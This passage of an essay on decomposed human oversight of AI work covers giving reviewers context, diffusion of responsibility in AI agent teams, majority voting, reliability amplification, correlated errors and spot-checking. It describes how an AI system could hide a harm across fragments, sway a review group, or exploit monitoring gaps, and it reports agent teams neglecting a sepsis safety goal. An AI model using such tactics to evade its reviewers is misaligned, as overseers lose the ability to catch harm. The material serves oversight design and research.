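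The law professor Jonathan Zittrain had warned of this a decade earlier. Zittrain (2008), in *Ubiquitous Human Computing*, argued that small online tasks can deprive people of the chance to judge the "moral valence" of their work. Someone considering a career at a tobacco company can weigh what the company does, but a person who labels one picture for a penny often can't. Spammers were already exploiting this by offering free pornography to people who solved captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and then using the answers to post on other sites. Zittrain (2009), in *Work the new digital sweatshops*, imagined Iran's leaders paying crowd workers to match photographs of demonstrators against the faces of the country's 72 million citizens, which would look to each worker like an ordinary face-matching task. He put the cost at $17,000 per protester.

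A similar report, the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), by reporters at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, describes Appen, an Australian data company that held military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Ismail (a pseudonym) transcribed Somali recordings for Appen while living in a Kenyan refugee camp. One two-minute clip might feature someone in a market, and the next someone talking about a city's security. He and his friends asked each other what the work was about but couldn't figure it out. The reporters couldn't establish whether his tasks were connected to the military contracts, so it remains unclear whether he had a reason to object.

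Workers can sometimes guess a task's purpose from its content. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, recalls marking wildlife and solar panels in aerial images for a client called GeoHIVE on Mechanical Turk. She enjoyed the work until a task involved marking border crossings, with examples that showed footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. She suspected somebody would use the data to catch people and stopped after a few tasks. She and other workers then looked into GeoHIVE and found that its owner had contracts with the US departments of defence and homeland security. She still doesn't know what the labels were for, and acknowledges that the project may have been a good one.

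Kauffman describes leaving the work rather than reporting her suspicion to the client. A worker who leaves without giving a reason gives the designer no warning. Tracing the owner of GeoHIVE took a group of workers, and confidentiality rules can make such cooperation risky. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that platforms commonly list projects under nicknames, without naming the client, and that workers often have to sign agreements not to discuss the work elsewhere. The Communications Workers of America wants workers to be able to organise without fear of violating such agreements. Journalists and campaigners selected these cases because something seemed wrong, so the cases don't show how often better-informed workers would object.

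### Diffusion of responsibility

People who have enough context may still not act on it. In a group, each person may leave a problem for somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Bibb Latané and John Darley studied this in an experiment in which participants heard someone have a seizure. *The AI Bystander Effect* (tianpan.co, 2026) recounts that 85% of participants intervened when they thought they were alone with the victim, but only 31% did when they believed four other people could also hear it. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be about 84%, no better than for one person who thinks nobody else is there. The effect may be weaker in oversight, because the designer pays participants to look for problems.

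A detailed recent study of the effect tested AI agents rather than people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and their business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them. In each team, a manager agent split the work into eight modules, one for each of eight coder agents.

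With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 5 points or less for the two weakest models. More capable models did not always show larger gaps. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points.

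The coders worked in a shared workspace and could have run the whole program, so a lack of access does not explain the gap. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though that analysis is correlational and relies on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. On the recommender task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

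Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The most effective remedy combined a document that set out the safety requirements for the whole system with a safety lead who had to check the finished product and could change any file. Across models, this combination raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points over the ordinary team. The lead alone added about 26 points, mostly because the team tested more, found more problems and fixed more of them. The document alone added about 15 points. It seems to have made agents more cautious within their own modules, but it didn't make them more likely to test the program or discover harm.

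Human participants might respond differently. They get tired, worry about their pay and may fear reprisals. Some may also be saboteurs, whereas every agent in these teams was cooperative. But if the result carries over to humans, telling participants what a job is for won't be enough, and somebody will also have to be responsible for looking at the whole job.

### Restoring context, and what it costs

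Suppose context doubles the chance that a reviewer in the running example objects to a harmful job, from 15% to 30%, while false objections stay at 2%. One objection then raises the odds of harm to about 1 to 33, instead of 1 to 66.5, so the designer can justify a halt for harms half as large. Context could also change the rate of false objections. It can clear up an unfounded suspicion, but a participant who learns that the client is an army might object to everything.

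The cheapest measure is a short statement of purpose on every subtask. It should cover who asked for the job, what they will use it for and whom it could affect. The reasons Figure Eight's workers received would not be enough, because they explained the task but not its use. If the statement takes 30 seconds to read, it adds about 417 paid hours a week to the running example's 50,000 weekly reviews. It also reveals something about the client's plans to hundreds of people, though a designer can often withhold the client's name and still disclose that the work concerns, say, border surveillance. A true statement helps a saboteur choose which jobs to corrupt, and a dishonest designer can write a false one.

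A statement of purpose weakens the protection that low-bandwidth oversight provides, but the designer can limit the damage by choosing each statement from a fixed list. A list of 1,000 standard purposes multiplies the number of possible inputs by 1,000, from Christiano's 10⁸ to 10¹¹. He was unsure where between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ attacks would begin to appear, so a fixed list may not be safe, but it is much safer than a free-form explanation from the AI system under review.

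Zittrain and Kauffman also both propose letting workers opt out. Kauffman points out that platforms already exclude her from tasks because she doesn't own an iPhone, so they could let her exclude herself from work on weapons or surveillance. This would spare workers from doing things they consider wrong, but it would weaken oversight, because only people without doubts would be left to judge the job. A designer who offers an opt-out should at least count how many participants use it on each job, and have someone look at jobs that many people decline.

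Participants could also have a right to ask for more context, which takes extra time only when they use it. If they ask in 5% of reviews and spend ten minutes reading the extra material, this again takes about 417 hours a week. Only the people who ask see confidential details, and a log of requests can expose a participant who is systematically collecting a client's secrets. But participants have to notice that something is missing, which Ought's judges often failed to do. An AI system that explains its own work can also tailor a persuasive reply to each participant, so it is safer to let participants open records that existed before they asked, such as the client's original request and the neighbouring fragments.

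The designer can also group related subtasks. Suppose a job has 200 fragments, two of which are harmful only in combination. Each participant reviews ten fragments, and five participants review each fragment. If the designer assigns the fragments at random in each of five rounds, the two have a 9/199, or 4.5%, chance of landing in the same set in each round, and the chance that anybody sees both is about 21%. If the designer instead groups fragments that handle the same data, five people can see both, and the total number of reviews stays the same. However, those five people control everything the job does with that data, so a saboteur has fewer people to bribe. The designer can compromise by grouping the fragments in two rounds and assigning them at random in the other three. Grouping also requires the designer to know which fragments are related, and an AI system could hide a harm by disguising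 the connection, for instance by copying the data under another name.

The most expensive measure is to have one reviewer look at each whole job. At an hour per job, the 10,000 weekly jobs in the running example would keep 250 people busy full time. Many jobs will also be too large for one person to read, so the reviewer may have to rely on a map of what each fragment does and where its data goes. This works only if the map is accurate. Few organisations could afford to review every job this way, so it makes sense to reserve the measure for jobs that could do serious harm.

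A whole-job reviewer is easier to vet than hundreds of participants, and using one means fewer people learn the client's secrets. But she sees every message that an attacker could have hidden in the job, and a single person is a more obvious target for bribery or persuasion. The safety lead in the AI teams could change any file, and a human with that power could do great damage if corrupted. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the reviewer halt a job but not edit it or overrule another participant's objection. If someone then talks her into approving a harmful job, the other participants can still stop it.

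## Giving the same task to several people and comparing answers

A participant with plenty of context can still misread a fragment or skip it. Designers usually protect against this with redundancy, giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers, most often by majority vote. This works very well against independent mistakes but badly against mistakes that share a cause.

### Majority voting and the jury theorem

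Suppose a job consists of 100 yes-or-no subtasks, each participant has a 5% chance of getting any one of them wrong, and a single wrong answer spoils the result. With one person per subtask, the job has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of success.

Now suppose three people answer each subtask without conferring, and the designer takes the majority answer. If ε is one person's error rate, the majority can be wrong in two ways:

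- Two people err and the third doesn't. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3ε²(1 − ε).
- All three err, with probability ε³.

These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³. At a 5% error rate that is 0.73%, about a seventh of the rate for one person. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger groups.

| People per subtask | Answers needed | Chance that a subtask's majority is wrong | Chance that the job fails |
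|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 99% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.73% | 52% |
| 5 | 500 | 0.12% | 11% |
| 7 | 700 | 0.02% | 2% |

Tripling the cost raises the job's chance of success to only about 50%. Few real jobs are this fragile, but a job comes close if a wrong "yes" on any fragment could let malicious code through.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 1. With enough votes, the share that are correct settles close to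 each voter's probability of being right, which is more than half, just as the share of heads does over many tosses of a coin biased towards heads.

Majority voting increases errors when people are usually wrong. If each person errs 60% of the time, a three-person majority errs 65% of the time. The reviewers in the running example miss 85% of harmful jobs, so a majority vote among them would miss even more.

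Participants also differ in ability. If the designer knows that a participant is right with probability *p*, the best rule gives that person's vote a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9 and someone who is right 80% of the time gets 1.4, so one vote of the first kind outweighs two of the second but not three. A person who guesses gets no weight. Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study how well this rule performs when the designer has to estimate abilities from past answers. The rule also assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that errors are independent. They regard only the independence assumption as truly restrictive, since a designer can easily estimate how often each answer is correct.

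### Reliability amplification

Votes are easy to count when the answer is yes or no. In a tree such as HCH, people also write plans and subquestions, and there may be no majority because no two people write the same thing. In 2016 Christiano proposed a procedure for such cases called reliability amplification. He was concerned that combining agents also combines their failures. If an answer depends on ten agents, and each has a 1% chance of going wrong, the answer has about a 10% chance of going wrong. He considered severe failures, in which an agent that otherwise means well acts as an adversary with a small probability ε.

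For a single decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three agents at random.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Have each agent vote for every proposal it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If all three agents mean well, the chosen action should be fine. If two are adversaries, the vote probably fails, but the chance of this is only about 3ε². The procedure's success therefore depends on what happens when exactly one agent is an adversary, which has a probability of about 3ε. A random choice would pick the adversary's proposal a third of the time, so the failure rate would be about ε, no better than for a single agent. To do better, the well-meaning agents have to recognise bad proposals more often than chance. Suppose ε is 1%, and they reject the adversary's proposal nine times out of ten and choose at random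 otherwise. The failure rate then falls to about 0.13%.

A series of decisions is harder to protect. Each agent may have its own plan, and if the group takes one agent's first step and that agent then fails, the others can't continue because they don't know the rest of its plan. Christiano concluded that the agents would need to build a shared plan that any of them could carry on. For people, this means writing good handover notes, and in Ought's relay, just reading such notes could take much of a short turn.

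Engineers have long protected calculations against errors by running them three times and taking the majority result. Christiano expected judgements to be harder to protect, partly because a question can have many acceptable answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, the bad one looks no different from the rest, and no amount of voting will bring the failure rate below 1%.

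The procedure also needs agents of roughly equal ability. In a discussion between two humans and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence than its one vote gives it. Even if it can't get a terrible proposal adopted, it can persuade the group to choose the one with a subtle flaw from two honest proposals. A group of three is about three times as likely to contain an adversary as a single agent is to be one, so the group could be less safe than one agent. Human participants are more evenly matched, but a saboteur who knows the subject well has a similar advantage over people who don't. Deliberation also leaves each agent less time to think about its own proposal.

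Christiano hoped to alternate between splitting work, which makes the system more capable, and voting, which makes it more reliable. This works only if failures are already rare. Suppose splitting a question multiplies the failure rate by ten, and voting then reduces it from ε to 3ε², which is close to the best case. A failure rate of 1% rises to 10% and then falls to 3%, so each cycle makes the system less reliable, but a rate of 0.1% rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%. Failures must also be rare on every question. If one question contains a message that corrupts most of the people who read it, voting raises the failure rate on that question.

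### Layouts for cross-checking

Voting works best when participants reach their answers separately. The designer can encourage this by assigning subtasks at random, hiding who else has the same one, and collecting all the answers before showing anyone the others. Random assignment also prevents saboteurs from choosing the same subtask so that they can outvote everyone else on it. If 2% of participants are colluding and three people are randomly assigned to each of 100 subtasks, the saboteurs have about an 11% chance of holding a majority on at least one subtask. With five people per subtask, the chance is less than 1%.

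Once two people agree, a third can't change the majority, so the designer can ask two people first and call in a third only if they disagree. The verdict is the same as in a full three-person vote, as long as the third person answers without seeing the first two answers. At a 5% error rate, the first two disagree on 9.5% of subtasks, so 100 subtasks take about 210 answers instead of 300.

An AI system can replace one of the first two people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on six existing datasets covering skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection, geopolitical forecasting and criminal rearrest. A person and an AI system judged each case independently, and a second person decided when they disagreed. Compared with a majority vote of three people, this used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions and was up to 10 percentage points more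 accurate. It works best when the AI system is about as accurate as the people and makes different mistakes. None of the datasets involved an AI system judging its own work or that of a similar model, where the AI judge and the AI that did the work could easily make the same mistakes.

Older two-person layouts have no tiebreaker. Economists call such a layout a hierarchy if a job needs approval from both people, and a polyarchy if it needs approval from only one. A hierarchy stops more harmful jobs than a polyarchy, but also more harmless ones. Berger and colleagues tested a more flexible layout, in which the designer can adjust how readily the AI system raises an alarm. The more alarms it raises, the more jobs go to a second person.

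Another common approach is to have a second person review the first person's answer. Checking an answer is often quicker than producing one, and a reviewer can correct plans and reports as well as yes-or-no answers. However, the reviewer sees the first answer before forming her own view and may accept it too easily. If each person has a 5% error rate, she would have to catch more than 85% of the first person's errors, without adding any of her own, to match the error rate of a three-person vote.

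### When everyone makes the same mistake

People who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as noise or heat. In decomposed oversight, participants also share the designer's instructions, which is why adding reviewers doesn't protect the hospital's access log. A misleading description could also fool all of them, as could a shared bias, such as the tendency of Ought's judges to believe what they read.

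Applying the jury theorem separately to each kind of situation may satisfy its assumption that errors are independent, but it can violate the assumption that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Among subtasks with equally misleading descriptions, people's remaining errors may well be independent, but most people will be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If 2% of subtasks have descriptions that fool most people, a majority vote will get about 2% of subtasks wrong even with a thousand participants on each. A job that needs all 100 of its subtasks done correctly would then fail 87% of the time.

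Participants who consult the same AI model also make the same mistakes. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) uses a standard model of this kind of influence, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π².

We can extend the voting formula to this case. V(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³ is the error rate of a three-person vote when each person errs with probability *x*, and we assume the AI model has the same error rate ε as the participants.

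1. With probability ε, the AI model is wrong. Each participant then errs with probability π + (1 − π)ε.
2. With probability 1 − ε, the AI model is right. Each participant then errs with probability (1 − π)ε.
3. The error rate of the vote is therefore ε × V(π + (1 − π)ε) + (1 − ε) × V((1 − π)ε).

The table applies this to the job of 100 subtasks, assuming that the participants and the AI model each have a 5% error rate and that errors on different subtasks are independent.

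| Answers copied from the AI model | Correlation between participants | Job fails with three people per subtask | Job fails with five people per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 52% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 57% | 18% |
| 30% | 0.09 | 81% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 95% | 94% |

Each participant's error rate is 5% in every row, so a designer who measured only individual accuracy would see no difference. If participants copy less than about 47% of their answers from the AI model, a large enough group can still outvote its mistakes. Above that, most participants will be wrong whenever the model is, and the error rate of a very large group approaches the model's 5%. When participants copy half their answers, adding people beyond five makes the vote slightly worse.

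A more accurate AI model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the model errs only 1% of the time and participants copy half of their answers from it. Each participant's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but with five people per subtask, the job fails 43% of the time instead of 11%. This happens because participants who copy from the same model share its errors, so comparing their answers is less likely to reveal a mistake.

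Statisticians often express this loss as a number of effective votes. If *k* voters have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models, from seven companies, that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error patterns. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

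More elaborate ways of combining the answers recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, except for one method that helped on some data and hurt on others. Human panels did better. Kohli simulated groups of ten people from existing human labels, and these groups were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The labels were for short language questions, so judgements about code or research might be more or less correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) considers agents that are each right 80% of the time. Given the correlations measured between AI models from different developers, voting would leave between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, however many agents voted. Participants who use different AI models may therefore still make many of the same mistakes.

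### Evaluators who know the AI's answer

Participants can also converge on an AI model's answer while honestly trying to check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that used specialised questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and most participants knew little about the subjects.

In the first study, 192 people from Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, answered four questions each. They then discussed each question with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by accepting all of the AI's initial answers, which were right 75% of the time.

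Half the participants also read arguments from the AI for both possible answers before the discussion. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they did better on questions where the AI's initial answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite a wrong initial answer from the AI. In 40 of them, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in several ways. In 20, the chatbot itself argued for the right answer. A model that deceived people consistently wouldn't help them in either of these ways.

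The second study gave people more time and better evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each for at least $840. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. The second wave of participants earned $15 for each correct answer and showed the same pattern. Half the freelancers also received research questions written by GPT-4, but these didn't help. That half scored 73%, and the others scored 74%.

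Someone who knows nothing about a subject can sensibly lean towards a source that is right 75% of the time. But participants' own research, which should have exposed the wrong answers, worryingly made them more confident in those answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Current models would get more of these questions right, which would give people even more reason to trust them and make the remaining errors harder to notice.

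Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group is small, but even with a similar average, working without AI answers can make voting more accurate. If three people are each right 73% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 82% of the time. If all three adopt GPT-4's answer, their majority is right 75% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people without AI help also share some misconceptions.

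### How many participants use AI

A designer can withhold the AI's answer, but participants may consult an AI model on their own. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured this in July and August 2025 with a survey about drones and privacy. They recorded when people copied questions and pasted text from elsewhere, and asked at the end whether they had used AI. In the basic version of the survey, these signs pointed to AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. If 84% of participants copied the same AI model, and both the model and people working alone were wrong 5% of the time, a three-person vote would be wrong 4.7% of the time, hardly better than one person working alone.

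Suspected AI answers were more similar to each other than the other answers were. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together or one person was running several accounts. A designer who pays for five answers there might therefore not get five independent opinions, and possibly only one.

Researchers who collect written answers have noticed the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected such answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI-generated answers, and about a third of the 44 recognized them partly because different workers gave very similar answers. More of the 100 may have received AI-generated answers, since not everyone looked for AI use and some of it is hard to detect. Earlier estimates cited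 in the paper suggest that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use AI to write text. Rates may be lower for simple yes-or-no subtasks, where AI saves less effort.

Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with about 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question. Oversight subtasks are harder to monitor than surveys, because someone who answers yes or no doesn't need to paste anything.

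AI agents that operate a web browser can complete a whole task without the participant. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave three of them a version of the survey that asked people not to use AI. Gemini's and Claude's agents refused every time, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30 attempts. An agent's refusal is weak protection because a participant can switch to another agent or write a different prompt.

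Because a ban is hard to enforce, designers should also try to make participants' errors less alike. They can have people commit to an answer before seeing an AI's view, and count that first answer separately. They can also ask different questions about the same fragment. In the hospital example, one participant could say whether the code matches its description, while another says who might be harmed if it ran. An instruction that misleads the first person may not mislead the second, although the designer can no longer just count votes. Designers can then use seeded tasks to measure how often participants make the same mistakes, and estimate from that how many effective votes the scheme gets.

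## Spot-checking a sample of the work

Comparing participants' answers with each other can't reveal a mistake they all share. The designer needs a trusted answer from outside the group to catch it. Such answers are expensive, so designers usually get them for only a sample of the work.

### Known-answer questions and later review

School exam boards in England use both common methods. Ofqual, the exams regulator, explains in *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) that most boards use "seeds" when examiners mark on screen. Seeds are students' answers that senior examiners have already marked. The boards mix them at random into an examiner's other work, and she doesn't know which they are. If her mark differs greatly from the agreed one, the board may pause her work, retrain her and recheck what she has already marked. Examiners who mark on paper instead send samples of their finished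 work to a more senior examiner. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016).

Decomposed oversight can use the same methods. For a known-answer question, the designer prepares one careful answer and can then put the question to hundreds of participants. But participants who compare notes may learn to recognise these questions, and some oversight questions have no single right answer. Reviewing real answers afterwards avoids the recognition problem and corrects mistakes in the actual work, but a trusted person must spend time on every answer checked. Known-answer questions measure individual participants, but a designer can also test the scheme itself by planting whole harmful jobs.

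### How many checks it takes

Suppose a participant corrupts a share *p* of her answers, and a checker picks *n* of them at random. Each picked answer is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one corrupted answer is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 60 checks and 5% of answers corrupted, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

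| Share of answers corrupted | 25 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 11% | 45% |

These figures assume that the checker recognises every corrupted answer. If she recognises only half, the chance that 60 checks catch someone who corrupts 5% of answers falls from 95% to 78%. Finding a wrong answer doesn't prove sabotage. An honest participant who errs 5% of the time will have three wrong answers in 60 on average, the same as a saboteur who corrupts 5%. The checker has to look at what the wrong answers have in common, such as whether they all let data leave the organisation.

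A saboteur who cares about a single answer is much harder to catch. In the running example, she reviews 500 jobs a week, and if she wants one malicious job approved, she can review the other 499 honestly. A random sample of 60 includes the corrupted answer only 12% of the time, and the designer would have to check 475 of the 500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Known-answer questions won't catch her, because she answers them honestly too.

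Choosing checks by how much harm a wrong answer could do works better against this kind of saboteur. If only ten of her 500 jobs can send data outside the organisation, a checker can review all ten. Giving the same job to several people also helps, because the saboteur then has to corrupt their answers as well as her own.

### When most participants are unreliable

Checking each of 100 reviewers 60 times a week takes 6,000 checks. A designer can avoid most of this work by grouping participants who agree with each other and checking the groups instead. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) proved in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that this can work even when most participants are hostile.

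In their setting, *n* raters score *n* items between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, which means that their scores match the designer's on average and that their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. Each rater scores up to *k* randomly chosen items, and the designer scores *k*₀. The goal is to pick out the best fraction β of the items. The idea behind the method is simple:

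1. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one group of at least α*n* people.
2. Saboteurs can form groups of the same size. But there are only *n* raters, so at most 1/α separate groups of size α*n* can exist. If 20% of raters are reliable, there are at most five.
3. The designer scores some random items and keeps the group that agrees best with those scores.

Finding the groups is the difficult part, because two raters who each see a few items out of thousands will rarely have any in common. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore use a table with a row for each rater, marking the items that the rater would put in the top fraction β. The reliable raters' rows should be identical, which gives that part of the table a simple structure. The algorithm fills in the table to fit the known scores while keeping the structure of the whole table simple. It also limits how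 many items each row can mark. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top scores to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

The theorem states that, with 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the best possible choice, as long as

- *k* is at least some constant times 1 / (βα³ε⁴), and
- *k*₀ is at least some constant times log(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²).

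Neither expression contains *n*. The designer's work doesn't grow with the number of items because she only has to tell a limited number of groups apart. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy of her sample depends on its size, not the population's. If the share of reliable raters halves, each rater has to do eight times as much work, but the designer does only slightly more.

The overseer needs her own scores when reliable raters are a minority. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters honestly favour items 1 to 3 over items 4 to 6. Another 40 collude to do the reverse, and imitate the honest raters' level of agreement and rate of small errors. Swapping the item numbers would turn each group's scores into the other's, so no analysis can show which group is honest without a score from outside the pool of raters.

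The theorem is less useful when harm is rare, because it concerns average quality. In the running example, suppose harmless jobs have a quality of 1 and harmful ones 0. If the designer approves 9,980 jobs, including all 20 harmful ones, their average quality is only 0.002 below perfect. To rule this out, ε must be below 0.002, which makes 1/ε² more than 250,000. The designer would do better to review all 10,000 jobs herself. The method is better suited to problems where bad items are common, such as a dataset full of spam.

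### Removing hostile participants

Later work uses trusted answers to remove saboteurs one batch at a time. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) assumes that the designer can consult an "oracle", a trusted source that always gives the correct label.

The idea is easiest to see with 100 workers, of whom 20 are honest and never make mistakes. The workers answer a yes-or-no question.

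1. If more than 80 of them agree, at least one of those must be honest, so the answer is correct and the designer accepts it.
2. Otherwise, each answer has at least 20 supporters. The designer asks the oracle and removes everyone who was wrong, which is at least 20 people.
3. With 80 workers left, the designer accepts any answer that more than 60 support, and so on.

After at most four questions to the oracle, only honest workers remain. Saboteurs therefore have to answer correctly or risk removal. In general, this takes about 1/α oracle answers, however large the dataset is.

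Zeng and Shen extended an earlier version of this method to honest workers who sometimes make mistakes. Their version also removes some honest workers, so it works only if it removes saboteurs faster. Their guarantee requires the honest workers' error rate to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of workers who are honest. If 20% of workers are honest, they must be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. An error rate of 5% would require more than 80% of workers to be honest, which means saboteurs would already be a small minority.

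### When the designer is wrong

Both results assume that the trusted answers are right. Steinhardt and colleagues define reliable raters by their agreement with the designer, and say it is unclear whether raters who rank items very differently should be called reliable. This definition makes sense for spam, but in the hospital example, participants who answer "no" to deletions of the access log when the designer's answer is "yes" form a consistent group. The algorithm would find this group, compare its answers with the designer's and discard it. If the designer acts as the oracle in Zeng and Shen's method, a single such disagreement is enough to remove someone. Making these methods better at removing saboteurs therefore also makes them better at removing people who are right when the designer is wrong.

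Ordinary known-answer questions have the same weakness. *Quality Management*, by the data company Appen, explains that Appen compares workers' answers to test questions with the job owner's answers and uses the results to remove low performers. A worker who correctly disagrees with the owner can therefore be removed for it.

Exam marking offers some evidence about how often the official answer deserves this trust. *Hard to Mark*, a study of why examiners disagree, separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from cases where the evidence or the mark scheme allows more than one legitimate mark. Ofqual (2019) points out that if some examiners give an essay 7 marks and others give it 8, it is hard to call the 8 a mistake. Yet *Marking consistency metrics – an update* acknowledges that the seeding system doesn't capture these alternative marks.

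Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, tested the official marks on 10,786 seeds from 724 exam papers. At least five junior examiners had marked each seed. Benton measured how well the official mark and the juniors' average mark correlated with the same students' results in other exams. The juniors' average correlated slightly better, even though the averages included marks from examiners whom the board later stopped for inaccuracy. In science and mathematics, the correlations were 0.793 for the juniors' average and 0.788 for the official mark. In a group of subjects that included the humanities, where marking takes more judgement, they were 0.771 and 0.744.

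Averaging cancels out individual errors, so this doesn't show that a typical junior examiner is better than a senior one. Results in other exams are also an imperfect measure of how good one exam script was. But when several participants disagree with the designer's answer in the same direction, the designer should consider that the answer may be wrong.

### Independent checkers and questions that can be reopened

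Exam boards allow some disagreement by setting a tolerance. According to Ofqual's *Exam marking: how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018), an examiner might pass a seed (a pre-marked answer) worth eight marks if she is within one mark of the official score, while a one-mark question would probably have no tolerance. Most oversight subtasks resemble one-mark questions because their answers are either yes or no, so any mismatch should prompt somebody to look at the question again.

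Appen already does this to some extent. Workers can contest a test question, and a review page shows the job's owner how often workers missed and contested each one (*Guide to: Test Question Review Page*). In an example from *How to: Monitoring Test Questions*, every worker called a tweet negative although the official answer was "neutral". The workers were right, and Appen tells the owner to correct the answer. If too many workers miss and contest the test questions, Appen automatically pauses the job.

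This protects a large group of dissenters better than a lone dissenter. The page lists the most contested questions first, so a problem that only one worker has noticed will be near the bottom. The owner who wrote the answer also decides whether it was wrong.

A designer could instead have someone re-examine every mismatch before it affects a participant's score. If known-answer questions make up 5% of the 50,000 weekly reviews in the running example, and participants miss 5% of them, there will be 125 mismatches a week, which take about 21 hours to re-examine at ten minutes each. Most will be plain errors, but the person re-examining them should ask whether the job could do harm, as well as whether the participant followed the instructions.

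The checker should also be independent of the designer. Someone who is outside the designer's chain of command and can see the client's original request is more likely to notice that a deletion hides snooping. The same checker can supply the trusted scores in Steinhardt and colleagues' method without changing the mathematics. "Reliable" then means agreeing with the checker, so the scheme still depends on one person's judgement. Averaging the scores of several checkers with different backgrounds reduces this dependence.

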